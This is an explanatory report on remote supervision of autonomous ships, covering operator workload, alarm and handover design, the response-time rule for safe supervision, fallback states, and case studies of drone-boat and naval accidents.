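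A second operator can take some of the calls. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet when a critical event occupies the first. Participants thought this arrangement could be fragile with a larger fleet. The backup must also understand the other vessels before they can help, and in widespread fog they may be just as busy. A centre that plans for such conditions needs enough people for its worst hour, which reduces the savings.

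### Displays that show what the automation intends

A better display could shorten each intervention by helping the operator understand the vessel's situation sooner. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), designed a radar screen with three layers of information about the software:

- **Decision.** The screen shows the ship's planned track over three steps of six minutes each, its next change of course or speed, and whether it intends to give way.
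- **Analysis.** Colours mark the ships that the software considers most important, and labels give the type of encounter. The screen also shows where the ship has room to manoeuvre.
- **Input.** The screen marks every vessel the software has detected and shows the state of its sensors.

The decision comes first because a supervisor mainly needs to know whether the software can avoid the collision, and can look at its reasons afterwards. This order makes sense for an operator with several ships. But if the software has missed a vessel, only the input layer would help, because the vessel would appear on camera but have no marker on the screen.

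Van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations to test the layers, varying the type of encounter, the amount of traffic and the room to manoeuvre. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports a controlled experiment with 34 navigators. The layers affected the navigators' situation awareness (their grasp of what was around the ship, what it meant and what would happen next) and their task performance, but the experiment found no effect on mental workload.

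That is encouraging, because extra information could easily have overloaded people. But the scenarios involved one supervised ship in conflict with one other vessel at a time, and left out bad weather and technical failures. An operator responsible for six ships may not have time to look through three layers for each.

Other results are mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments in several safety-critical fields, found that some displays of this kind improved awareness, while in other studies the effect depended on the design and on what the researchers measured. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) tested similar layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a ship simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them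 predict what would happen next. The layers did not improve every level of awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions, a possible sign of automation bias.

Another approach is to explain why the software chose one manoeuvre over another. Jose and colleagues tested a system that compares its proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn the other way. For each comparison, a short text gives only the factor that most favours the proposal, such as passing distance or compliance with a rule. The system also simulates the encounter in advance so that the explanation appears before the manoeuvre is due.

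The four officers in the study watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four they declined came in one encounter, in which two ships approached head-on. In that encounter, three officers wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a rule. For someone supervising several vessels, such a radio conversation could turn a quick approval into an intervention of several minutes.

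The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the software but were less sure that they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that reading the explanations added to the workload. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the planned track was clear enough, while another expected explanations to save time in encounters with several ships. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations on request.

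Nobody timed the officers' reading, but at roughly four words a second, a 40-word explanation would take about ten seconds to read. That is less than 2% of the ten minutes in the cargo-ship example but almost a third of the fast ferry's 32 seconds. The officers saw explanations in every encounter, so the study cannot show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

### Designing alarms and handovers

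An operator supervising several vessels depends on alarms to know where to look, but existing alarms are often a poor guide. On one hybrid ferry, engineers told Man and Persson that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of faulty battery sensors. On another, a power failure could set off hundreds of alarms at once. One remote centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation, and its systems did not all work the same way.

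False alarms take up time that another vessel may need. If half the calls in the six-vessel example were false and took as long as the real ones, eliminating them would cut the chance of an overlap from 22% to about 12%. That is almost as good as halving the fleet. Making the alarms less sensitive would be a bad way to reduce false calls, since the operator would then miss more real problems.

Repeated minor alarms can also hide a serious problem. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes how the four diesel generators on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil on the morning of 23 March 2019. Engineers acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off Norway, the generators shut down and the ship drifted towards the shore with 1,373 people on board. The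 engineers restarted the generators when the ship was about ten minutes from grounding. A system that grouped the 18 alarms and accounted for the storm ahead could have given one clear warning hours earlier.

Porathe proposes a single screen that appears when a ship needs attention. An icon shows the kind of encounter, including the other ship as it would look from the bridge. An orange border means the operator need not act yet. The screen also shows the weather, the software's brief analysis and its proposed manoeuvre. The operator can choose an alternative with a click. A shrinking red circle shows how long the operator has before the ship carries out its own proposal.

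Such a countdown is especially useful when two vessels call at nearly the same time. Suppose one ship calls with eight minutes left, another calls moments later with two minutes left, and each needs three minutes of attention. An operator who helps them in the order they called will reach the more urgent ship a minute too late. If the operator starts with the urgent ship, the other still has about five minutes when its turn comes. But the countdown can be wrong, because the software behind it will sometimes misinterpret the situation, as Porathe acknowledges.

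The operator also needs a simple way to intervene. Porathe doubts that people who rarely steer will keep the skill to do so, and suggests that they instead set a new heading and speed or move points on the planned route, with a joystick kept for emergencies. Setting a heading tolerates communication delay better than continuous steering. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays of more than about one second could be unacceptable during time-critical manoeuvres.

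Kongsberg Maritime, a Norwegian equipment maker, is developing screens that normally show the crew ashore only the most critical information about each ship, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (2026). When a ship raises an alert, the screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of them.

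This should make switching between ships easier, because the relevant information is already on the screen when the operator turns to a ship. But operators see little of the surrounding traffic until the software detects a problem, so they are unlikely to notice a boat that the software has missed.

### What remote centres do in practice

Most centres still have one operator for each vessel, as Christensen and colleagues reported in December 2025. In *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, an article on uncrewed survey vessels, Gilissen (2026) sees the start of a move towards having each operator oversee several. Haagensen (2026) writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that the survey company Ocean Infinity can oversee several coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East from one onshore centre. Operators there monitor the vessels' activity and intervene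 when necessary.

The survey company OMS Group opened a remote operations centre in Singapore in September 2026. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) reports that it employs certified master mariners as vessel pilots and is preparing to deploy several uncrewed vessels in different places. Cargo shipping is moving more cautiously. In July 2026, the electric ship *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, was still awaiting final approval and had two people on board who could take control.

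Plans for larger fleets involve far fewer than the 20 vessels in the fan-out example. One operator told Man and Persson that two navigators and one engineer might supervise four to six ferries, or two or three ferries per navigator. MUNIN, an early European research project on autonomous ships, envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean, an average of ten minutes an hour for each ship. In complex waters an operator would have fewer ships, and during mooring probably just one. Porathe suggests planning each shift around these differences and telling the automation how quickly an operator can respond.

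Staffing figures are hard to compare because "supervising" covers very different work. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites an international technical specification with four modes of operation. In one, the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet, while in another, the operator controls a ship directly. Someone who can instruct ten ships may be able to steer only one. A centre's safe capacity therefore depends on how many ships could need direct control at once.

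Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated, in realistic conditions, that one operator can safely supervise several vessels. Christensen and colleagues knew of no such demonstration at the end of 2025, and the company accounts from 2026 show that centres are adopting the practice but not how safe it is. A convincing trial would include busy traffic, long watches and boats that the software misses, and would record whether operators responded in time when two vessels needed help at once.

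Such a trial would need many overlapping calls. Even if operators responded in time to all 300 overlapping calls in a trial, the true failure rate could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. The six-vessel example produces 32 overlaps a day, so collecting 300 would take about ten days, and a 1% failure rate would mean a late response roughly every three days.

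## The timing rule for safe supervision, and what happens when nobody responds

A person can safely leave the controls of an automated vessel only if the automation can keep it safe for longer than that person needs to come back and take over. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, express this condition as a comparison of two times:

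T_DL > T_MR

- **Maximum response time (T_MR)** is the longest time an operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
- **Response deadline (T_DL)** is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the vessel safe before a person must be in control or a fallback must start.

The rule compares the longest time the operator might take to respond, T_MR, with the shortest time the automation can operate before it needs help, T_DL. Both can change during a voyage. T_MR rises when the operator goes to bed, and T_DL falls when traffic gets heavier. Each automated function also has its own deadline, and the shortest one sets T_DL for the ship. If the collision-avoidance software can operate without help for eight minutes but the engine controls can do so for only three, T_DL is three minutes.

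### What the two times measure

*Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) words the definition of T_DL differently, as the time from when the automation detects a potential problem to when it must begin a fallback. The 2021 definition does not mention detection and refers only to how long the automation can maintain safe operation.

The difference matters if the software delays the alert after detecting a problem. If it detects a problem ten minutes before a fallback must start but takes two minutes to raise the alert, T_DL is ten minutes by the 2020 wording, yet the operator has only eight. A fair comparison measures both times from the alert. The rule offers no protection against a boat that the software never detects, because neither time starts.

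Both papers give indicative response times:

| Where the operator is | Fjørtoft and Rødseth | Rødseth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At the controls, overseeing the automation | Under 10 seconds | About zero |
| On duty but busy with another task | Under 2 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Elsewhere, possibly asleep | Under 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |

Both papers present these figures as rough. The ten-second figure looks too low, since the simulator experiments suggest that even someone watching the screen needs more than 20 seconds. For a sleeping crew, the two estimates differ by a factor of two.

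To calculate T_DL, Fjørtoft and Rødseth map the states a vessel can pass through on its way to a fallback. For each path, they add up the minimum time in each state, and T_DL is the smallest total. For example, thickening fog might lead to a fallback in 20 minutes, an approaching ship in 10 and a radar failure in 2. T_DL would then be 2 minutes, even if fog is far more likely than a radar failure.

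This calculation is hard in traffic because it depends on what other people decide to do. A boat running parallel to a ship, 0.3 nautical miles away and at the same speed, is not on a collision course, but if it turns straight towards the ship at 15 knots, it can cover that distance in 72 seconds. Rødseth and colleagues consider it generally impossible to know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. The time actually available may therefore be shorter than a T_DL that assumes every vessel will hold its course.

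### Leaving room for the manoeuvre

T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, but at that point the vessel has not begun to turn. T_DL must therefore end no later than the last effective manoeuvre. If a designer instead measures the time until the collision, the condition becomes:

time from alert to collision > T_MR + control delay + time needed for the manoeuvre

In the earlier fast ferry example, an operator who was ready after 40 seconds would have five seconds left before the collision but would be more than eight seconds too late for an effective manoeuvre.

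A fallback can need more room than the operator's manoeuvre. If two cargo ships closing at 30 knots need one mile for a turn, but the automation's fallback has to begin at two miles, T_DL ends two minutes earlier than it would for the turn alone. Otherwise the automation would still be waiting for the operator when it was too late for the fallback to help.

### The rule applied to three vessels

The table applies the rule to three head-on encounters at illustrative distances. The ten minutes for a master asleep in a cabin is the longest emergency estimate in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues. The 30 seconds for an operator already watching is an assumption, because no experiment has established a maximum.

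| | Ocean passage | Harbour ferry | 35-knot boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds | Two ships at 15 knots each | Ferry and motorboat at 6 knots each | Uncrewed boat at 35 knots, small boat at 5 |
| Distance at the alert | 10.5 nautical miles | 250 metres | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Distance needed to manoeuvre | 1 nautical mile | 60 metres | 0.15 nautical miles |
| T_DL | 19 minutes | 31 seconds | 32 seconds |
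| T_MR | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Margin | 9 minutes | About 1 second | Under 2 seconds |

The ocean passage's comfortable margin depends on how quickly the master responds and on the other vessel. If the master needs the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues suggest for a sleeping crew, the rule fails by a minute. If the other vessel is a 5-knot wooden fishing boat and the alert comes at 3 miles, T_DL is six minutes. An officer on the bridge could respond in that time, but it is too short for a master in bed.

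The harbour ferry and the 35-knot boat have almost the same deadline, because other boats in the harbour are hidden until they are close. Both cases satisfy the rule only in theory. An operator busy with another task for a minute would miss either deadline. Even an attentive operator of the fast boat would miss its deadline if the alert came at 0.3 miles instead of 0.5.

### Why the slowest responses decide

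An average response time is a poor guide to whether the rule holds. The masters in the survey needed about three minutes on average in an emergency, but with a five-minute deadline, at least ten of the 47 (21%) would have no margin or arrive too late.

A master may need longer than even the slowest answer in a survey. If the 47 masters were a random sample, the next master asked would have up to a 1 in 48 chance, about 2%, of needing longer than any of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in 1,000 exceeds a limit, a company would need about 3,000 responses in a row within that limit. Few ships will have that many emergency calls, so companies would have to rely on drills, in which people may respond faster than they would to a real call at three in the morning.

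When one person supervises several vessels, T_MR also includes the longest time they might be busy with another vessel. If that is three minutes and they then need 30 seconds to respond, T_MR is three and a half minutes.

Sometimes the operator never responds, because they are ill, have fallen into a deep sleep or have lost the data link. No finite T_MR covers these cases. The practical solution is to choose a limit that almost all responses will meet and to give the automation a safe action to take when no response arrives in time.

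### The operational envelope

The timing rule needs a record of who is responsible for what, and in which conditions. The operational envelope provides this by describing the conditions a vessel is approved to operate in and how people and automation divide the tasks in each. Developers of automated cars use a narrower idea, the operational design domain, which covers the conditions a system can handle. According to Lloyd's Register, a ship-classification society, the envelope adds how tasks are allocated and the changes from one state to another.

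Fjørtoft and Rødseth divide the possible situations into four regions:

- **Automation alone.** The automation can handle these situations without help.
- **Human required.** A person must steer or supervise.
- **Automation with human backup.** The automation may find a solution, and a person must step in if it does not.
- **Fallback.** The vessel has left its envelope and enters a fallback state, the lowest-risk condition the automation can reach when it cannot continue and nobody responds.

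The human-backup region is a problem for the timing rule because nobody can calculate T_DL in advance. The software might take five seconds or five minutes to determine that it has no solution. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that designers either set a fixed time within which the software must call for help or treat the situation as one that requires a person from the start. If designers do one or the other throughout the envelope, every situation has a known deadline. This arrangement is called constrained autonomy.

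The envelope must also give each function exactly one assignment for every combination of conditions. Otherwise, the operator and the automation could each be waiting for the other to act. Rødseth and colleagues use a Norwegian cargo route between Orkanger and Trondheim as an example. They group its 20 sailing legs and port operations, counting both directions, into six types of operation. Under their scheme, automation navigates in ordinary traffic, and a person takes charge in port and in dense traffic.

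One proposal would let regulators approve a ship for a new route if all the route's conditions fall within the existing envelope. That would save repeated work, but the envelope would have to list everything that affects T_DL. Traffic density alone would not be enough, for example, because two routes with equally dense traffic may have very different numbers of small wooden boats.

*MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) adds two warning stages between normal operation and fallback. When wind, visibility or another measure passes a limit, the ship first asks the remote centre for assistance, then calls for direct control if conditions worsen. In the paper's example, normal operation has a T_MR below 20 seconds and a T_DL below 30 seconds. The upper limit on T_MR makes sense, but the one on T_DL would allow a deadline of five seconds. Normal operation should instead have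 a lower limit on T_DL, such as 30 seconds.

IMO's non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, uses the same structure. If one system stops working as designed but the ship can still operate within its envelope, it is in a "degraded state". If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state. The Code calls for "ample time" for a person to take over but gives no number, so each designer still has to justify one.

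### Ways to restore the margin

A vessel that fails the timing rule needs a longer T_DL, a shorter T_MR or a smaller envelope. The table shows three ways to lengthen T_DL for the 35-knot boat. Each calculation keeps the distance needed to manoeuvre at 0.15 miles, although a slower boat would need less.

| Measure | Assumption | T_DL |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 knots, alert at 0.5 miles | 32 seconds |
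| Slow down beforehand | 15 knots | 63 seconds |
| Warn earlier | Alert at 0.8 miles | 59 seconds |
| Let the automation act first | Slow from 35 to 10 knots in 10 seconds at the alert | 76 seconds |

Slowing down beforehand is the most dependable of the three because it works even if the software detects the small boat late, but it lengthens every trip. An earlier warning requires better sensors or a more sensitive alarm, and a more sensitive alarm would cause more needless calls.

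If the automation acts before the operator does, the boat can travel at full speed until there is a reason to slow down. Fjørtoft and Rødseth raise this possibility for when T_MR is too long for T_DL, but don't specify how it should work. In this example, slowing at the alert more than doubles the operator's time. Slowing at the alert can't help if the software has missed the other boat, and it could surprise a vessel following close behind.

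Keeping the operator at the controls shortens T_MR. On an ocean passage, it can cut T_MR from ten minutes to less than one. It helps little in the 35-knot example, where the operator is already watching. It also gives up most of the savings from having one person supervise several vessels.

The remaining option is to restrict the conditions in which the boat may go fast. A company could allow 35 knots only by day, in good visibility and away from small-boat traffic. This removes the encounters with the shortest deadlines, provided the boat can detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions and slow down in time.

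### When nobody responds

In an example by Rødseth and colleagues, the automation signals the remote operator to intervene when traffic becomes too dense, and keeps steering in the meantime. If T_DL runs out before the operator takes control, the ship enters a fallback state, in which it might stop and hold its position.

Designers have to specify this last step. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism of a standard for automated cars. One of its levels relied on the driver to take over, and Inagaki and Sheridan wanted it to state that the car must reach a minimum risk condition by itself if the driver does not respond in time.

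The term "minimum risk condition" is more accurate than "safe state". Rødseth and colleagues use it because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may have no fully safe option. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for remotely driven road vehicles, citing the view that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold.

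A car can usually brake to a stop and stay there, but a ship without power drifts with the wind and current and cannot steer. Holding position as a fallback takes working engines, a reliable position fix and enough thrust for the weather, so it may be unavailable after the failure that made it necessary.

Stopping may also leave the ship in another vessel's path, as happened to the ferry in the NTNU simulator. In the earlier example, two cargo ships approach head-on from 6 miles apart at 15 knots each, and collide in 12 minutes if neither acts. If one begins to stop at once and takes eight minutes and one mile, the other reaches it after 20 minutes. The stop gains eight minutes but does not prevent the collision, so one of the ships still has to turn.

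The MASS Code therefore calls for more than a single emergency stop. Designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and show that it keeps the situation from getting worse. A fallback should not create an "intolerable risk". Some ships may need several independent fallback states. On the ocean, slowing down while keeping enough speed to steer may be better than stopping. In a narrow channel, the ship may first have to move out of the way.

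A vessel also needs a safe way to leave its fallback state. For road vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds that regulations and standards largely leave this step unspecified. European rules require confirmation that the original cause has gone, but give little guidance for when it hasn't. The MASS Code includes recovery in the fallback procedure and calls for it to be defined in advance and testable. For a ship holding position, the returning operator would need to know why it stopped and what traffic has arrived since.

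### The 2025 drone boat accidents

A stationary boat can be hit by other vessels, as happened during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. An uncrewed boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software problem, another uncrewed boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported in August 2025.

The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and riding up on a wave just before impact. The boat appeared to continue on its course afterwards. Reuters identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and The Maritime Executive judged from the video that the stalled boat was probably Saronic's and the moving one BlackSea's.

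The public reports do not establish whether the stalled boat had entered a planned fallback state or had failed. They also do not establish whether the moving boat detected it, whether the software raised an alert, or whether anyone had time to intervene. The accident is good evidence that a stopped boat can still be in danger, but without these details it does not show that a supervisor responded too slowly.

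On 23 June, in a separate test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water and was rescued. The Maritime Executive reports that a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Reuters quotes no named investigator on the cause of either accident, but one anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both to a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

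The June accident suggests that a vessel's fallback state should also prevent the engine from starting on a stray command, because people may have to approach, board or tow the vessel after it stops. The reports do not say whether the towed boat had such a safeguard.

### Manoeuvres that buy time

The automation could make a short, cautious manoeuvre and then wait for the operator, instead of stopping. Christensen and colleagues, who tested a handover in a Norwegian harbour, designed their system for this wait. They point out that stopping is not always possible and can increase the danger.

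The system works from one camera image. Software marks which parts of the image are water and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay clear of everything else. A vision-language model then picks one path or chooses to hold position. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any moment. If the model fails to answer or gives an invalid answer, the vessel holds position.

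The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbour images, ten for each of four hazards: a flag that marks divers, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. At least 11 people rated the options for each image. An option counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved it.

| Method | Acceptable choice in 40 scenes |
|---|---|
| Best vision-language model | 27 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 |
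| Always hold position | 18 |

Holding position failed this test in more than half the scenes. The hazards were unusual, so the result does not show how often stopping would be wrong in ordinary traffic, but it is a good reason not to make stopping the only fallback. The model did better than the fixed rules, although 40 scenes are too few to be sure by how much. It still made an unacceptable choice in 13 scenes.

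The best model took about 16 seconds to answer, half the deadline of the harbour ferry in the earlier example. While it waited, the ferry would need a simpler response, such as slowing down. Models newer than those of 2025 may answer faster and choose better.

The models did worst on hazards that were small in the image. For example, 64% of their answers about diver flags were in the worst-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with about 1% for fires. The researchers used AI to add the fires and signs to real photographs, which may have made those hazards easier to spot.

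In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the chosen path took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The gain was small and varied widely, partly because a vessel at 1 knot covers only about 31 metres in a minute. The simulation started with the vessel at rest, so it does not show that the method could prevent a collision when a boat is already travelling fast towards another.

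### Unattended bridges on the ocean

Ships have the largest margins on long ocean passages, and companies have begun to study leaving the bridge empty there. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported in June 2026 that the South Korean technology company Avikus had launched such a study with the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS.

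The test case is an ore carrier that can carry about 325,000 tonnes and spends much of its working life in open ocean. Polaris will use the ship's operating data to decide when the bridge may be unattended, taking into account how quickly the crew can respond. ABS will assess the safety of the design. The report describes the start of the study and gives no results. Avikus expects unattended bridges to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

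Engine rooms already work in a similar way. As Wróbel and colleagues note, duty engineers on many ships rest in their cabins while on watch and respond when an alarm sounds. But engine alarms monitor machinery that is permanently connected to sensors, while an empty bridge depends on software to find objects outside the ship, some of which reflect radar poorly.

The timing rule gives the distance at which the software must raise the alert:

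alert distance = closing speed × T_MR + distance needed to manoeuvre

If the ore carrier needs 2 miles to manoeuvre and meets another ship head-on, each at 15 knots, a 10-minute response requires an alert at more than 7 miles, and a 20-minute response requires one at more than 12. Allowing 3 minutes for the radar tracker to become accurate adds 1.5 miles to the detection distance in each case.

Large ships that broadcast their positions by AIS are often detectable at such distances. If a response takes ten minutes, the system must detect a 5-knot fishing boat coming the other way while it is more than 6.3 miles away, and raise the alert while it is more than 5.3 miles away. If the radar cannot pick up a wooden boat that far away, an officer has to stay on the bridge wherever such boats fish, even if the sea is almost empty.

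## How reliance on automation can cause accidents

An officer who stays on the bridge can respond sooner than one asleep in a cabin, but must still notice the problem and know how to take control. Relying on automation can make people worse at both. They may accept its output without checking it, stop paying attention during long quiet periods, lose skills they no longer practise, or be mistaken about which mode is active and who has control.

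### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a system reports, or to stop checking because it has reported nothing. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes both errors in a simulated flying task. Some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, while others had only the ordinary instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice, even though the other instruments contradicted it and were always correct.

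At sea, an officer might turn to avoid a duplicate track that they mistake for a second ship, or might not look out of the window because no alarm has sounded. Missing a boat is usually the more dangerous error, because nothing prompts the officer to look for it. The experiment tested students, so it does not show how often trained officers make such errors.

### Long, quiet watches

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about supervising machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails, but people are bad at watching. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display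 where very little happens.

An alarm can replace some human monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Similarly, a supervisor has to notice when the collision avoidance software has missed a boat.

Participants in the NTNU ferry experiment watched for at most 30 minutes, barely long enough to reach the point where Bainbridge expected trouble. An officer on a crewed ship has other work to do, such as plotting positions and answering the radio, but a remote supervisor watching a ship on an empty sea has a job much closer to the laboratory task.

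### Lost skill

Bainbridge argued that people get worse at tasks they rarely do, and that automation usually hands over control when something unusual has happened, so the person who takes over needs more skill than usual. The more reliable the automation, the less practice its operator gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The best evidence comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If the same holds at sea, an officer who rarely handles traffic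 will still be able to steer the ship but will be slower to work out which way to turn.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, apply similar reasoning to warships and advise against having a person monitor automation for long periods. They are also wary of the on-call arrangement that Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer, because it saves little work if the software can run alone only occasionally and leaves the operator without practice if the software runs alone almost all the time. An operator could therefore satisfy the timing rule by reaching the controls well before the deadline, yet no longer be good at avoiding collisions.

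Adding a second automated system to rescue the first does not necessarily help. If the rescue system fails too, the person steps in even later and knows even less about what has happened. Frizell and Weir would prefer designers either to keep a person in control with automated help, or to automate a task completely and accept that the automation will sometimes fail. They argue for this but report no experiment. Complete automation is also harder to accept for collision avoidance than for a pump, because a failure may kill people on another boat.

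### Mode confusion

The same control can have different effects in different modes. Turning a wheel steers the ship if that wheel has control, but does nothing if another station or the autopilot has it. Mode confusion occurs when people act on a wrong belief about which mode is active or which station or system has control.

Two naval accidents show how long this can take. Neither ship used AI, and the second accident was a grounding that involved no other vessel. But in both, the steering machinery worked, people were already at the controls, and they had roughly three minutes to respond.

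### USS *John S. McCain*, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait at about 20 knots. One sailor, the helmsman, was controlling both the steering and the engines. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both and ordered the crew to move engine control to a second position, the lee helm. Somebody accidentally moved the steering there too. The wheel stopped working, and the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

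The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that the ship's steering was available throughout, but from a different position.

This timeline combines the account in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, with the response time given by Soule (2022), who writes about organisational safety. The NTSB estimated the last chances to avoid the collision, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*.

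| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 4 minutes | The crew begins to move engine control, and steering moves too |
| 3 minutes 28 seconds | The crew's time to respond to the apparent loss of steering begins |
| About 2 minutes | The captain orders 10 knots, but the sailor at the lee helm slows only the port propeller |
| 80 seconds | Last chance for the tanker to avoid the collision |
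| About 1 minute | A station at the stern has control of the steering; the ships are about 330 metres apart |
| 30 seconds | Last chance for the destroyer to pass clear |
| 0 | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's port side |

The destroyer's crew had almost three minutes in which a manoeuvre could still have prevented the collision. Nobody reduced power for about the first minute and a half, while the ship drifted to port because nobody was applying the starboard rudder it needed to hold its course. The order to slow down then made the ship turn faster, because moving engine control had unlinked the two throttles, and they stayed mismatched for more than a minute without anyone noticing.

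Control of the steering also moved between the bridge and the stern more than once. During one change, the rudder swung 33 degrees to port. Singapore's investigators describe this as a steering test, while Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* attributes it to a rudder setting already in place at the stern station. In both accounts, the ship turned further towards the tanker. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

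According to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, the NTSB concluded that pressing the emergency override button at the bridge console would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* reports that the helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the system was already in backup manual mode.

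Backup manual mode had made the mistake possible because it let any station take control of the steering alone. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, people at both stations had to act before steering could move from one to the other. The captain preferred backup manual mode because he thought it gave a more direct connection to the steering, and captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too.

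The tanker's master could do little. The destroyer sent no radio warning, and 55 seconds before impact it still looked as if it would pass ahead of the tanker. The tanker's last chance to avoid the collision was 80 seconds before impact.

Confusing controls were only part of the cause. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24 hours. The sailor at the lee helm was on loan from a ship with a different control system. A rested crew that had practised transferring steering between stations might have found within seconds which station had control.

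### HMNZS *Manawanui*, 2024

On the evening of 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* was surveying the seabed off Upolu, Samoa. It was about half a nautical mile from a reef and heading towards it at 6 knots. The officer of the watch planned to turn to starboard in time, as on earlier survey runs, but did not realise that the ship was on autopilot.

The times below come from the bridge recording, as set out in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui*.

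| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes onto autopilot, heading for the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn to starboard, and the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart starts to sound, and nobody mentions it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer tells the supervisor that there is no steering to starboard |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters to push astern |
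| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew switches off the autopilot |

The ship reached the reef 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first failed turn, and the crew had less time than that to make a turn that could still have worked. The officer spent the first 70 seconds trying larger thruster angles and more power before telling the supervisor about the problem. The two then tried the bow thruster and full power astern. Nobody took the ship out of autopilot, though that was the correct first step for a thruster failure.

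The officer raised the power to try to avoid the reef, but the thrusters were still pushing ahead, so the ship sped up towards it. This left less time to respond. The ship covered half a mile in about three minutes, instead of the five it would have taken at a steady 6 knots.

The captain arrived 25 seconds after the call, faster than the three-minute average reported by masters in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues. But the officer told her that the engines were at full astern and the ship was not stopping. She had 39 seconds left before the grounding, and she had the same wrong explanation for the problem as everyone else. The crew took nearly ten minutes after the grounding to find the real cause. Everyone on board escaped, but the ship caught fire and sank.

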